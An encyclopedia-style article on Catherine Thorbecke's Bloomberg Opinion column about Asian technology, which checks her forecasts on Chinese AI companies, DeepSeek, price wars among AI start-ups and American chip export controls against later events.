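# Catherine Thorbecke's Bloomberg Opinion Column on Asian Technology and Chinese AI

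## The column, its author and the contest it covers

Catherine Thorbecke writes a column on Asian technology for Bloomberg Opinion, the commentary section of the financial news company Bloomberg. Much of it is about China's artificial intelligence (AI) companies, the American rules on which chips they may buy, and the two governments' halting efforts to discuss the dangers of AI. The column began in mid-2024, months before the Chinese start-up DeepSeek set off a fall in American technology shares, so it covers the period when Western investors and officials came to treat Chinese AI as a serious rival. Many of Thorbecke's forecasts are now old enough to check.

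### The columnist and the form

Roush (2024), in *Bloomberg Opinion hires Thorbecke to cover Asia tech*, announced the appointment on 11 June 2024 and said Thorbecke would be based in Tokyo. At the time, Thorbecke was writing about the effects of technology on society and culture for CNN Business. Thorbecke had previously spent more than six years at ABC News, most recently in charge of its digital coverage of business and technology.

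The first Bloomberg column is harder to date. In *China's AI, DeepSeek, could deep-six Silicon Valley*, Olson (2025) remarked in January 2025 that Thorbecke, a colleague at Bloomberg Opinion, had written about DeepSeek "in June", which can only mean June 2024. Unless Olson misremembered the month, the DeepSeek column must have appeared less than three weeks after the hiring notice, so it was among her first and may have been the very first. The Japan Times was also running her column by late August. The oldest entry on its *Catherine Thorbecke* page, about Japanese start-ups, is dated 23 August 2024.

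The columns are short, with one from June 2025 running to about 700 words and one from October 2026 to somewhat under 900. Bloomberg attaches a notice to them, as it did to *China’s AI Dragons Risk Choking Each Other* (2025), that the views are Thorbecke's own and not those of the editorial board or Bloomberg LP.

Thorbecke's opinion columns contain a good deal of reporting. For the June 2025 column, Thorbecke compared companies' app-store revenue using a Bloomberg Intelligence analysts' note, drew on a count of AI tools in a Chinese government register, and cited what two Chinese chief executives had told a conference the year before. Another column, whose opening appears on Asharq Al-Awsat's *Catherine Thorbecke* page, begins with arguments Thorbecke overheard in the halls of China's top AI summit. A third begins with a sketch of Zhang Peng, the chief executive of the Chinese start-up Zhipu,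 in a T-shirt and square-framed glasses. For *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, Thorbecke (2026) worked mainly from documents and other people's reporting, including a DeepSeek research paper and a Chinese government framework on AI safety. Readers can check these facts separately from the conclusions Thorbecke draws from them, since one can be right when the other is wrong.

Bloomberg keeps the column behind a paywall, but the Japan Times, the Taipei Times, the Singapore broadcaster CNA, the Indian broadcaster NDTV, India's Deccan Herald and the American site Jewish World Review have all carried it. Each outlet dates its own copy, so the dates for a single column can differ by several days. Bloomberg posted the June 2025 column on 26 June at 7 p.m. universal time, when it was already the 27th in Tokyo. Advisor Perspectives (2025), a site for American financial advisers, ran it on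 28 June and the Taipei Times (2025) on 30 June. Some differences come only from time zones. Jewish World Review dates Thorbecke's *AI armageddon looks different from China* (2026) 15 September 2026, while CNA posted it just before 6 a.m. on the 16th in Singapore, when it was still the evening of the 15th in New York.

Editors also adapt the text. CNA puts "Commentary" before the headline, and NDTV has done the same with "Opinion". The Taipei Times changed "may" to "might", described an analysts' note from "last week" as recent, and added Chinese characters after the names of companies and executives. These changes don't alter the sense, but a quotation taken from a newspaper copy can differ by a word or two from what Bloomberg published, and the copy can be dated several days later.

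### What the column covers

The subject is Asian technology in a broad sense, and Chinese AI shares the space with a good deal else.

| Subject | Headline | Republished |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese AI | *China's AI strategy relies on frenzy and frenemies* | The Japan Times, 30 July 2025 |
| Chinese AI | *Chinese AI Videos Used To Look Fake. Now They Look Like Money* | NDTV, 4 February 2026 |
| Chips | *Espionage and tariffs can't tarnish TSMC's crown* | The Japan Times, 8 August 2025 |
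| TikTok | *China's silence on U.S. TikTok ban speaks volumes* | The Japan Times, 30 September 2024 |
| TikTok | *What A 'Win-Win' TikTok Deal Means To China* | NDTV, 26 September 2025 |
| SoftBank | *The magical thinking of Masa Son* | The Japan Times, 24 June 2025 |
| Japan | *Japan urgently needs an AI vibe shift* | The Japan Times, 25 March 2025 |
| Robots | *AI robots are coming, and they'll be made in Asia* | The Japan Times, 19 December 2024 |
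| Online harms | *South Korea is facing deepfake porn crisis* | The Japan Times, 13 September 2024 |
| Online harms | *Banning teens from YouTube won't keep them safe* | The Japan Times, 14 September 2025 |

TSMC, in the third row, is the Taiwanese company that manufactures most of the world's advanced chips, and SoftBank is the technology investment group that Masayoshi Son founded in Japan. The outliers include an August 2024 column about the Chinese video game *Black Myth: Wukong* and its maker's attempt to keep feminism out of players' livestreams, and a January 2025 column about China-backed hackers inside American power grids and telephone networks.

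The Japan Times lists twenty of Thorbecke's columns between August 2024 and September 2025. Only about a fifth are mainly about Chinese AI, and as many are about Japan. A Tokyo newspaper naturally picks columns about Japan, so the list is a poor guide to the column's overall mix of subjects. Safety became a frequent theme in 2026. Two columns in September and another in early October were about what the United States and China might do together about dangerous AI systems.

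### Chips and the export controls

An AI model like the one behind ChatGPT is a very large collection of numbers, called parameters or weights. Training adjusts those numbers repeatedly until the model's output improves. This takes an enormous amount of simple arithmetic, and graphics processing units (GPUs) suit it because they do many calculations at once. The American company Nvidia designs the leading ones. No single chip is nearly enough, so developers split the work among thousands of linked chips, which have to keep passing results to one another. It therefore matters both how fast a chip calculates and how fast it exchanges data with the others, which engineers call interconnect speed. Demand for chips continues after training because every answer a finished model gives a customer also takes computation.

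*DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, treats computing resources, better algorithms and better training data as separate sources of AI progress. It cites an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI that the computing resources behind AI were growing 4.6-fold a year, while better algorithms and model designs added a further threefold gain, for a combined 13.8-fold gain a year. A company that cannot buy the best chips can still improve its algorithms, as Chinese companies have done successfully. But its American competitors can adopt the same improvements and run them on more hardware. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, has argued that developers put such efficiency gains back into training smarter models.

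This dependence gave Washington leverage. On 7 October 2022 the Biden administration introduced export controls that banned the sale to China of chips above set thresholds for both processing power and interconnect speed. According to CSIS, officials knew the rule would block Nvidia's A100, then the market leader, and the upcoming H100. They expected Chinese customers to fall back on the V100, a much weaker chip from 2017, and assumed Nvidia would need years to design a product that exceeded only one threshold.

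Nvidia needed far less time. Its chips contain electrical fuses, which the company can blow after manufacture to switch off a faulty part and save the rest. Nvidia blew fuses on finished A100s to cut their interconnect speed below the threshold without reducing their processing power, and sold them in China as the A800. The H800, the Chinese version of the H100, needed minor re-engineering. Both chips were close enough to the originals that there was practically no demand for large-scale smuggling while they were legal.

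Former officials told CSIS that the government understood the problem by December 2022. It did not act until October 2023, when it changed the thresholds to cover the A800, the H800 and comparable chips from other makers. In the intervening year, Nvidia's disclosed sales to China exceeded $9 billion, though that sum includes chips with little use in AI. The delay makes the policy harder to judge, because Chinese developers kept training models for some time afterwards on hardware they had bought legally before the rules changed. Nvidia's next chip for the Chinese market, the H20, had even lower performance to comply with the 2023 rules, and later became the subject of a separate dispute.

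The controls also cover the machines that make advanced chips, because China would have little need for Nvidia if it could make its own chips in large numbers. Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications and chip design company, and the manufacturer SMIC are trying to do this. CSIS supports the controls but expects them at best to slow and disrupt Chinese efforts.

### Open-weight models and the gap in late 2026

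OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the weights of their most capable models private and sell access through subscriptions and APIs. Developers of open-weight models publish the weights, so anyone with suitable hardware can download the model, run it privately and adapt it. Thorbecke, like most journalists, usually calls such models "open-source". The term is slightly loose, because a company can release its weights and still keep its training data and methods secret. Open weights matter for policy mainly because publication is hard to undo. A government can ban an app or a website, but copies of the weights stay on the computers of everyone who has downloaded them.

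Most leading Chinese developers have published models, including DeepSeek, the e-commerce group Alibaba (with its Qwen family), the start-up Moonshot AI and the internet company Tencent. The Bloomberg explainer *Why China's Affordable AI Is a Worry for Silicon Valley* puts Qwen downloads at more than a billion by January 2026, ahead of the Llama models from Facebook's owner Meta. It also cites Alibaba's count of more than 200,000 models that others have derived from Qwen. Developers have made versions of DeepSeek's R1 for finance and medicine. Downloads measure interest better than use, since one engineer can download a model many times without building anything with it.

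*Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (2026), from the Takshashila Institution, an Indian policy research centre, gives a figure closer to actual use. It cites a study by OpenRouter, a service through which programmers send requests to many different models. The study covered 100 trillion tokens, the fragments of words in which models process text, and found that the share of Chinese open-weight models rose from 1.2 per cent in late 2024 to nearly 30 per cent in late 2025. This figure overstates the Chinese share of AI use in general, because OpenRouter's customers compare and switch between models, and the study does not count questions typed directly into ChatGPT.

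Which country leads depends on the models compared. China leads in open-weight models. The Takshashila Institution found in August 2026 that open-weight models from Meta, Google and Nvidia trailed Chinese ones on tests of coding, general intelligence and work as agents, meaning systems that carry out tasks in several steps by themselves. American companies lead at the frontier, among the most capable models of any kind, and do not publish the weights of those models. Thorbecke described Chinese systems in October 2026 as "just months behind". People in the Chinese industry accept that they trail. In the same column she cites Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, who wondered whether Chinese AI was yet advanced enough to run into the risks that American companies were debating.

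The lag has been surprisingly stable. In early 2025 CSIS judged DeepSeek's models broadly comparable to the best American ones of mid-2024, a lag of perhaps half a year. Almost two years later the usual estimate is still in months, though both are rough judgements about different models. A lag of months is not necessarily small when the whole field moves quickly. At the rate of progress that Epoch AI estimated, 13.8 times a year, the combined effect of hardware and algorithms grows about 3.7 times in six months, which may be enough to separate a model that can finish a difficult task from one that cannot.

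### Three disputes

Thorbecke's columns on this contest return to several disputes, including how strong China's AI industry is and whether restrictions on chips, apps and models work. The industry has produced capable models at low prices, but its market is so crowded that few companies have found customers willing to pay. Observers disagree about whether this competition will make the survivors formidable or merely exhaust them. As for the restrictions, China's steady lag of some months is consistent both with the view that they are holding it back and with the view that they have failed, since Chinese companies have kept pace despite them. The size of the gap cannot show which view is right without some idea of what would have happened without the restrictions.

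The remaining dispute is about safety. American executives and politicians often argue that strict rules at home would give China the lead. Thorbecke (2026), in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, rejects that reasoning and calls for talks between the two governments despite their rivalry. Who is right depends partly on the other two disputes, because a pause for safety might put the American lead at greater risk if that lead is narrow and the chip controls do little to protect it.

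## Chinese AI companies: what the column foresaw and what happened

Thorbecke has argued since 2024 that Chinese technology companies are stronger than most people in the West assume. In mid-2025 she added that China's AI companies might be the greatest danger to one another.

*China hasn't destroyed the tech sector. It's sharpened it*, Thorbecke's 2024 column, argued that Xi Jinping had redirected China's technology industry towards fields that add to national power, such as AI and advanced manufacturing, and had given it a sense of mission. The column rejected the belief that Beijing had wrecked the industry, although there was good evidence for that belief. Start-ups had become scarcer since 2018, and the market values of Alibaba and Tencent had fallen by hundreds of billions of dollars. The column cites research suggesting that many Chinese technology companies would probably match or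 pass Western ones within about a decade. That forecast runs to about 2034, but several of Thorbecke's predictions about AI companies have already been tested.

### DeepSeek before and after the crash

DeepSeek began as the AI research unit of High-Flyer, a hedge fund that had used AI to trade shares since 2015. In 2023 the fund turned the unit into a separate company that aimed to create human-level AI. According to *Uncomfortably close*, the motives of its founder, Liang Wenfeng, were not purely commercial.

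DeepSeek first affected its Chinese competitors by pushing down their prices. In May 2024 it released V2, a model that performed very well for its cost, and within weeks the country's biggest technology companies had cut the prices of their own models to almost nothing. *The race to lead China's AI sector heats up* (Lim, 2024) described the cuts on 22 May. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, priced its best Doubao model at 0.8 yuan (about 11 US cents) per million tokens, or roughly 750,000 English words. Alibaba cut some prices by up to 97 per cent, and a few hours later the search company Baidu made two of its lighter models free for businesses.

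Lim's article did not mention DeepSeek, but more specialised coverage did. KrASIA's *LLM prices hit rock bottom in China* named V2 as the catalyst, and an article on interest.co.nz later gave the same account. Thorbecke's June 2024 column on DeepSeek was early, but the company was already publicly known. Olson cited the column to show that DeepSeek's growing abilities had been "public for months", and did not say it had predicted anything. On that evidence, Thorbecke deserves credit for noticing the company, but not for foreseeing its effect on the stock market.

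Recognizing China's progress in AI still took some judgement, because well-informed people read the same facts differently. In August 2024, Tobin and Metz (2024) reported in the New York Times that China was catching up with the help of open-source models. The essayist Gwern (2024), who knew DeepSeek's models, thought they were very cheap but useful only for some things, and described Chinese developers as "mostly just chasing Western taillights". In December, on EIG's *AI and the Global Battle for Tech Supremacy* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding stood by an essay that had called China a "fast follower".

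DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasons through a problem before it answers, on 20 January 2025. Olson put its cost at $6 million in computing power, excluding salaries and earlier research. Businesses could use it for 55 cents per million input tokens, against $15 for OpenAI's equivalent. On 27 January Nvidia's shares fell 17 per cent. The company lost almost $600 billion in value, a record for any publicly traded American company, according to Prospect's *The AI race shows no country can go it alone* (2025). The Economist's *China is having another AI moment* (2026) puts the loss across American markets at $1 trillion. Investors briefly feared that the huge sums going into chips and data centres had been wasted, but the damage to Nvidia's valuation lasted only a few days, according to Guo and Xu's *Why China can't win the AI-led industrial revolution* (2026).

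Thorbecke's *Why Chinese tech keeps surprising the West*, which appeared in the Japan Times on 31 January, blamed the shock over DeepSeek on the insularity of America's technology elite and the unintended effects of American restrictions. This explanation came after the event, but the column also predicted that DeepSeek would not be the last Chinese product to cause a shock. That prediction came true within six months, though it had no deadline and did not define a shock.

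### The Little Dragons

In *China's AI Dragons Risk Choking Each Other*, a column of 26 June 2025 that the Taipei Times also ran, Thorbecke suggested that Chinese AI companies might have more to fear from each other than from American chip rules. The leading start-ups, known as the Little Dragons, looked most exposed to this competition because Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent could afford to lose money for longer.

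The column's most striking figures come from Apple's app store, where China's top ten chatbots earned $1 million in the year to May 2025 and ChatGPT alone earned $669 million. Most of the $1 million came from Baidu's Ernie Bot, which had stopped charging consumers in March, so the Chinese total was likely to fall further. But these figures leave out Android phones and everything that AI companies sell directly to other businesses. Even OpenAI earned only a small part of its revenue through Apple's app store. Guo and Xu put its total revenue at $12 billion, about eighteen times as much. The comparison is good evidence that Chinese consumers weren't paying for chatbots, but it isn't a reliable guide to what Chinese AI companies earned.

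Thorbecke also cited a count of more than 3,700 registered generative AI tools in April 2025, with regulators approving 250 to 300 more a month. At that rate the total would double in a little over a year. But one company can register several tools, so the number of companies is a better measure of how crowded the market is, and that number has hardly changed. In *China's AI Strategy Relies on Frenzy and Frenemies*, Thorbecke cited a state media count of more than 5,000 AI companies in July 2025, and Lin (2026), in *Forged in a Knife Fight*, gives 5,100 in June 2026. The counts may use different definitions, but neither suggests that companies were disappearing in large numbers.

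Thorbecke's forecast of a shakeout became firmer during 2025. In July she wrote that some companies would not survive the next "five or 10 years". In October she called a painful shakeout inevitable in *China's AI Dragons Must Survive 'Involution' to Conquer the World*, while admitting that it seemed far off. Involution, *neijuan* in Chinese, is young people's slang for working ever harder for ever smaller rewards. Open-weight models make involution worse for the companies. When Moonshot released its Kimi K2 model in July 2025, Alibaba took only about a week to update Qwen and improve its scores on the same kinds of coding task. Users benefit from this, but Moonshot had very little time to make money from its lead.

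Local politics may also be delaying the shakeout. Lin, a former CIA analyst and American diplomat, counts more than thirty provincial governments that finance AI companies of their own choosing, each hoping to produce the next DeepSeek. Companies with provincial funding can keep operating after a private investor would have given up. Xi has questioned whether every province needs to develop AI, and in 2025 Beijing began a campaign urging companies to compete on quality instead of price.

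The campaign had little visible effect on AI prices. Zhang Peng, Zhipu's chief executive, told Thorbecke in 2025 that the discounts were "part of a process" and that prices would eventually return to a more reasonable level. Prices fell again in 2026. In May, DeepSeek made a 75 per cent discount on its flagship model permanent, leaving the model more than ten times cheaper than OpenAI's, according to Semafor's *Chinese AI startup DeepSeek slashes price of flagship model*. The electronics maker Xiaomi cut a price by 99 per cent. eWeek's *DeepSeek V4 Pushes China's AI Rivals to Slash Prices* describes how some companies paired their cheaper tokens with subscriptions to keep a regular income.

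Thorbecke was right about the price war, but the start-ups have coped with it better than she feared. Moonshot came closest to failing. Moonshot's Kimi chatbot lost ground to DeepSeek in 2025, sliding from third to seventh place in China by monthly users, according to the newsletter Memorandum. Investors nevertheless valued the company at just over $4 billion that December and at more than $20 billion in May 2026, and by June it was seeking a new round at $30 billion. Zhipu and MiniMax both listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. None of this proves that the companies can make a profit, because valuations reflect investors' hopes. But Thorbecke thought the start-ups were at higher risk because they had less money than the giants, and that disadvantage had shrunk.

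DeepSeek's fundraising also raises a doubt about her ranking of the dangers. The company refused outside capital at first. Lin reports that by June 2026 it was in advanced talks to raise $7.35 billion in a round led by a state-backed AI fund, and that it preferred investors who could provide computing infrastructure to those offering only cash. For DeepSeek, at least, a shortage of computing power seems to have been a more pressing problem than competition.

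Thorbecke had also warned that politics might keep Chinese companies out of foreign markets, where customers are more willing to pay. She was referring to foreign governments' restrictions on DeepSeek, but Beijing became an obstacle too. Meta bought the AI company Manus for $2 billion in December 2025, and the following April Chinese regulators ordered the two companies to undo the deal.

### Kimi and the "new normal"

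*Are DeepSeek Moments the New Normal?* (Thorbecke, 17 November 2025) discussed Kimi K2 Thinking, Moonshot's latest open-weight model. The model ranked second, behind OpenAI's GPT 5.1, on an index of model intelligence from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, and a partner at the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures called it a "turning point in AI". Thorbecke added that the model had reportedly cost $4.6 million to train and that more American start-ups were building on Chinese models.

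The ranking deserves more weight than the cost. CNBC got the $4.6 million figure from an anonymous source, according to *China's AI Upstart Moonshot Stuns Silicon Valley Again* (2025). Moonshot also built K2 Thinking on Kimi K2, which it had released in July, so the figure may leave out much of the earlier work. The column's idea was not new. *Kimi K2 and when "DeepSeek Moments" become normal*, a July article in the Interconnects newsletter, had made the same point about the earlier model under nearly the same title.

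The column's forecast has held up well. Moonshot released K2.5 in January 2026. The model could handle images as well as text, and Moonshot had trained it to divide a job among several agents working at once (Willison, 2026, *Kimi K2.5*). In June The Economist judged that America's lead might be at its smallest in over a year. That summer Zhipu (now called Z.ai abroad) launched GLM-5.2 and Moonshot launched Kimi K3, within about a month of each other. Open Forum's *Will Chinese models win the AI price war?* rates both as nearly as intelligent as their competitors from OpenAI and Anthropic, and far cheaper. Fortune's *Has the AI race shifted from U.S. vs. China* (2026), a commentary from August, goes further, describing "capability parity" between cheap open models and closed ones. That is too strong, at least for the frontier, where Thorbecke still put Chinese systems some months behind in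 October.

Strong Chinese releases have become normal, but they still surprise Western observers. Open Forum wrote that Chinese labs had "stunned the world, again", and The Algorithmic Bridge's *Moonshot is Chinese But Its AI Models Are From Another Planet* asked in July 2026 whether K3 was a new "DeepSeek moment". Thorbecke's January 2025 headline about Chinese tech that keeps surprising the West describes this reaction better than her headline about a new normal.

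### Robots, video and six questions

In December 2024 Thorbecke forecast that AI robots were coming and that Asia would make them. She named China, Japan and South Korea, and cited a Citigroup projection of 1.3 billion AI robots by 2035 and 4 billion by 2050. By June 2025 she had narrowed the forecast, writing that the race was at an early stage but that many signs pointed to China. Citigroup's 2035 projection can't be checked for another nine years, but Chinese companies are already building the machines. TIME profiles Peng Zhihui, whose start-up AgiBot makes robots that stack shelves, fold clothes and pour tea, and who credits China's supply chains and manufacturing. AgiBot fits the forecast, though one start-up can't show that Asia will dominate the industry.

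The AI video column, which NDTV ran on 4 February 2026, is harder to judge. Thorbecke argued that while attention stayed on large general models like DeepSeek's, the real contest was shifting to products that people would pay for. The year's main events did not show this shift. GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 were general models, and the price cuts mostly lowered what developers pay to use such models. It will take several years of sales to show whether video becomes a good source of income, and the headline's phrase "Now They Look Like Money" included no amount or date.

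In *Six AI Questions I Want Answered in 2026*, published on 1 January, Thorbecke (2026) asked what is in AI companies' training data, how to measure artificial general intelligence (AGI), where the regulation is, what will burst the AI bubble, where the money is and whether AI will take people's jobs. The Star ran the same column as *Some artificial intelligence questions to be answered this year* (2026). The column is mostly argument, with a few forecasts.

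Thorbecke predicted that nobody would credibly declare AGI in 2026. She also explained that such a forecast is hard to judge because definitions of AGI differ. OpenAI's charter defines it as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, while OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly once used a target of $100 billion in profits. A model could meet one definition and fail the other. Thorbecke also thought the fight over disclosing training data would probably reach a decisive point during the year, although the European requirement she cited does not take effect until mid-2027.

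She expected more investors to start asking questions about the bubble, which was a safe prediction. She was more specific about a possible cause, suggesting that free and powerful open models might reduce what companies can charge for closed ones. That pressure is real. Semafor reported in 2026 that several firms buying AI had begun to complain of squeezed margins, just as DeepSeek was offering them a model at less than a tenth of OpenAI's price. She also thought profits would be especially hard to find in China, and that investors would eventually want more than promises. Moonshot's investors had not reached that point by June, when the company was seeking seven times its December valuation.

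Thorbecke had predicted that more companies would use AI as a cover for layoffs. In June she devoted a column to jobs, *China Is Planning for AI's Job Shock. America Isn't* (Thorbecke, 2026), and wrote that American companies were doing so. This is her own assessment of her prediction, and the news from China is easier to check. Courts in Hangzhou and Beijing had ruled for laid-off technology workers, on the principle that adopting AI does not justify firing people, and the government had reportedly begun to warn employers against such cuts. Thorbecke welcomed the rulings but thought lawsuits too slow for a shock of this size. She also thought that companies that can't easily dismiss people may hire fewer graduates, in a country where more than 16 per cent of young people in cities are already unemployed.

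### Weak demand or wide use

That unemployment figure is part of the best argument against Chinese leadership in AI. Guo and Xu, two economists at Stanford, accept that the Chinese state can produce a standout company like DeepSeek, much as the Soviet Union produced Sputnik. But they argue that an industrial revolution needs a long series of innovations that build on one another, and customers who can afford each one. American wages are high, so American companies have a strong reason to automate. China has weak demand, too much productive capacity, high unemployment and falling prices, and automation doesn't solve any of these problems.

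They add that the weakness reinforces itself, because paying users bring in revenue and data that a company can use to improve its models. By their figures, ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users, while the leading Chinese models had between 10 and 150 million monthly users each, mostly in China and often paying nothing. Serving more people would take more computing power, and the United States controls about 75 per cent of the world's total, while China controls 15 per cent.

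Events since January 2026 have weakened parts of this case. The releases from Moonshot and Zhipu make DeepSeek look less like an isolated success, and some Silicon Valley start-ups use GLM-5.2. Low wages haven't prevented automation either. Thorbecke's June column describes service robots taking over deliveries and robotaxis threatening the livelihoods of ride-hailing drivers. The point about money still holds, since the price cuts of 2026 are what one would expect when too many sellers compete for customers who won't pay much.

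Others think a country can lead in AI without the best model if it puts good ones to use more widely. Choyleva (2026), in *China is betting on spreading AI*, argues that China is pursuing frontier AI and deploying it widely at the same time, and that for the rest of Asia this may matter more than who has the smartest model. Low prices help, particularly with agents, which use far more computation than chatbots, and so do open-weight models. Lin cites a study in which Chinese open-weight models made up 17.1 per cent of AI model downloads worldwide, ahead of the American share of 15.9 per cent for the first time. On this view, involution is harsh but makes companies stronger. One speaker in INSEAD Knowledge's *China's AI Involution* doubts that China needs so many models but expects whoever survives to be "a very strong competitor globally". Lin agrees that involution has made Chinese companies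 formidable, but warns that firms in a constant price war neglect the basic research that later generations of AI will depend on.

The two sides disagree most directly about Chinese demand. An article from the Harvard Kennedy School lists the requirements for spreading AI through the physical economy, including manufacturers willing to use robots and AI agents in their factories and a domestic market deep enough for rapid commercialisation. Guo and Xu deny that China has such a market. Thorbecke's app-store figures don't settle the disagreement, because Chinese factories may buy robots even if consumers refuse to pay for chatbots.

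Thorbecke accepts most of the sceptics' facts but sides with their opponents on the outcome. She has written repeatedly about frugal consumers, companies without a business model and the waste of so many rivals building the same thing. Yet in July 2025 she judged China's plan, which relies on spreading cheap products around the world, "more strategic in the long run" than Washington's, and in October she described the domestic market as a fight club training companies for global competition. Her position is plausible but hard to prove wrong, because she could explain the failure of Zhipu or MiniMax as the shakeout she predicted and their success as the result of tough competition. To make it testable, she would have to say how many of the Little Dragons she expects to survive, and over what period.

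## Chip controls and bans: do they hold China back?

In 2025 Thorbecke thought the American chip controls had slowed Chinese AI without stopping it, and that President Trump was putting that gain at risk by using them in negotiations. She did not defend the controls outright or call for their repeal. She thought bans on Chinese models were largely futile once the developers had published the weights.

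### Slowed but not stopped

In April 2025 the Trump administration stopped Nvidia from selling China the H20, the chip it had designed to comply with the 2023 rules. Thorbecke's column on the decision, which the Taipei Times carried, started from the view that computing power was at the core of Silicon Valley's lead. DeepSeek had shown that China was not far behind in software, so advanced chips were the main advantage America had left. She wrote that the controls protecting that advantage were "porous" but "have no doubt bought time". Her best evidence was a remark by DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, that his company's biggest barrier was access to high-end chips, not money. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had also reportedly stockpiled H20s in the first quarter because they expected a ban.

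She gave two reasons to think the time would run out. The controls don't work without the Netherlands and Japan, which oversee parts of the semiconductor supply chain, and Trump's tariffs gave both countries less reason to cooperate. Huawei and SMIC were also working on substitutes. Some analysts thought they were a couple of years from a viable, though much slower, Chinese alternative to Nvidia's AI chips. By that estimate, the time would run out in about 2027.

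Her main complaint was that the H20 was about to become a bargaining point in the tariff talks, even though the chip controls were older than Trump's tariffs and had a different purpose. She warned that mixing the two disputes "risks losing both".

Her January column on the DeepSeek shock stressed the restrictions' unintended effects instead. The two columns are compatible, because a shortage of chips can slow a company and still give its government a reason to build substitutes. In a June column on Huawei, also in the Taipei Times, Thorbecke wrote that Beijing had wanted self-reliance before the American curbs but that outside pressure had made it redouble the effort.

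By July her verdict had hardly changed. The restrictions had slowed China's rise in AI but "failed to stop it", Thorbecke (2025) wrote in *Huang Is Right About the Real China AI Race*. She now focused more on a remark by Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, that it ultimately doesn't matter whether companies adopt American or Chinese models. If AI becomes a commodity, she reasoned, the winner may be the country whose models the rest of the world uses, and chip controls have little effect on that. She remained wary of Huang, who had billions of dollars in Chinese sales at stake. When he said later in 2025 that China would win the AI race, she wrote in *How Much of Silicon Valley Is Built on Chinese AI?* that the claim was simplistic and his motives were transparent.

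### What DeepSeek's chips show

The opposing camps made their cases within days of DeepSeek's shock to the stock market. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argued that the controls might be speeding China up. American companies with plenty of chips feel little pressure to use them efficiently, while Chinese engineers cannot simply add more hardware and have to find better methods. Once China makes its own leading-edge chips, which the article regarded as inevitable, it will have both the methods and the computing power. The article concluded that Washington would do better to invest at home than to hinder its rivals.

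Bloomberg's editorial board disagreed a day later. Bloomberg Law's *DeepSeek’s AI Triumph Shouldn’t Deep-Six Chip Curbs* (2025) called the models a "genuine accomplishment" but no reason to lift the sanctions. The Foundation for American Innovation's *DeepSeek’s Success Reinforces the Case for Export Controls* (2025) said the controls might not have had time to work, because they took full effect only in October 2023 and a new generation of chips takes two to three years to reach customers. Until then, Chinese companies could get by on older chips and clever engineering. The think tank expected the gap to widen as their stockpiles aged and Nvidia's new products improved. It also argued that efficiency makes chips more valuable, just as oil reserves would become more valuable if cars could go ten times farther on the same fuel.

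RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) disputed the claim that a shortage of chips leads to better ideas. Over twelve years, better algorithms had halved the computing power needed for a given result about every eight months, reducing it by a factor of about 262,000, and American companies had contributed to that progress without any shortage. Scarcity may encourage laboratories to use computing power sparingly, but it also limits how many experiments they can run. RAND added that if scarcity produced better ideas, poorly equipped start-ups would be leading the field. Both RAND and the Foundation for American Innovation wanted the controls extended to the H20 chip, which happened in April.

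DeepSeek is a poor test of the controls, because it did much of its work with chips that the controls did not yet cover. Its parent, High-Flyer, had more than 10,000 Nvidia A100s by mid-2022, before the first rules. DeepSeek reported training its V3 model on H800s. The run took 2.788 million GPU-hours, which at $2 an hour comes to the widely quoted $5.6 million. CSIS also cites an estimate by the consulting firm SemiAnalysis, based on anonymous sources, that the company and its parent had 10,000 H800s, 30,000 H20s and 10,000 banned H100s, and had spent $1.63 billion on servers. If so, the hardware cost almost 300 times as much as the run, and the H800s alone could have completed it in under twelve days.

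The analyst Ben Thompson pointed out that many of DeepSeek's techniques are ideal for chips with slow interconnects, like the H800. This supports DeepSeek's account of V3, although the company had a reason to hide any H100s. Thompson's point also supports Brookings, since the American rules seem to have shaped the engineering.

Liang's remark about chips supports the other side. He made it to the Chinese outlet 36Kr in 2024, according to UTS's *How Chinese AI Startup DeepSeek Made a Model that Rivals OpenAI*. DeepSeek was not yet famous in the West, so he was probably not trying to influence Washington.

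The gap between the two countries' models allows a rougher but more general test. On Guo and Xu's figures, the United States has five times China's computing power. If that ratio holds, both countries' algorithms are equally good and progress continues at Epoch AI's 13.8-fold a year, China should trail by the time it takes for progress to multiply by five:

log 5 ÷ log 13.8 ≈ 0.61 years, or about seven months.

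That is close to the lag that observers report, which suggests that Chinese developers have kept up in efficiency but have not made up for the missing chips. This is closer to RAND's view than to Brookings'. The same arithmetic is discouraging for supporters of the controls, because widening the ratio from five to ten would add only about three months to the lag. National totals are a crude measure of what a single laboratory can use, so the result is at best a rough indication of how long the controls can delay China.

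### Huawei's and SMIC's chips

How long that time lasts depends largely on Huawei. In early 2025, RAND thought Huawei was falling further behind. Its Ascend 910B chip was only 1.2 times as good as its predecessor, while the industry's leaders were tripling performance between generations. Some of Huawei's supply also came from outside China, since TSMC had made at least hundreds of thousands of restricted AI chip dies (the pieces of silicon that carry the circuits) for the company. SemiAnalysis blamed TSMC's weak checks on its customers, which a January 2025 rule was meant to fix.

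Thorbecke's June column accepted most of this. Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, had told the People's Daily that his chips were a generation behind, though clusters of them could match rival systems. The chips tended to overheat, and their software was far inferior to Nvidia's. State-owned firms and local governments had bought many of them, but most of the big technology companies had not yet placed major orders. She still thought Huawei was "on the cusp of a tipping point", because if DeepSeek or another leading developer built on its chips, others would probably have to follow. A month later she described Huawei's early plan for a chip that could run code written for Nvidia's. This would make switching much easier, but she called the plan a long shot.

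A year later there was stronger evidence that production was growing. The American Enterprise Institute's *The Lithography Loophole* (2026) estimated that China's several hundred older lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, could almost certainly produce millions of high-end dies for Huawei's AI chips in 2026. The institute wants the United States and its allies to restrict purchases and upgrades of these machines. Dutch and Japanese companies make them, so the finding supports both Thorbecke's point about allies and her warning that the window was closing.

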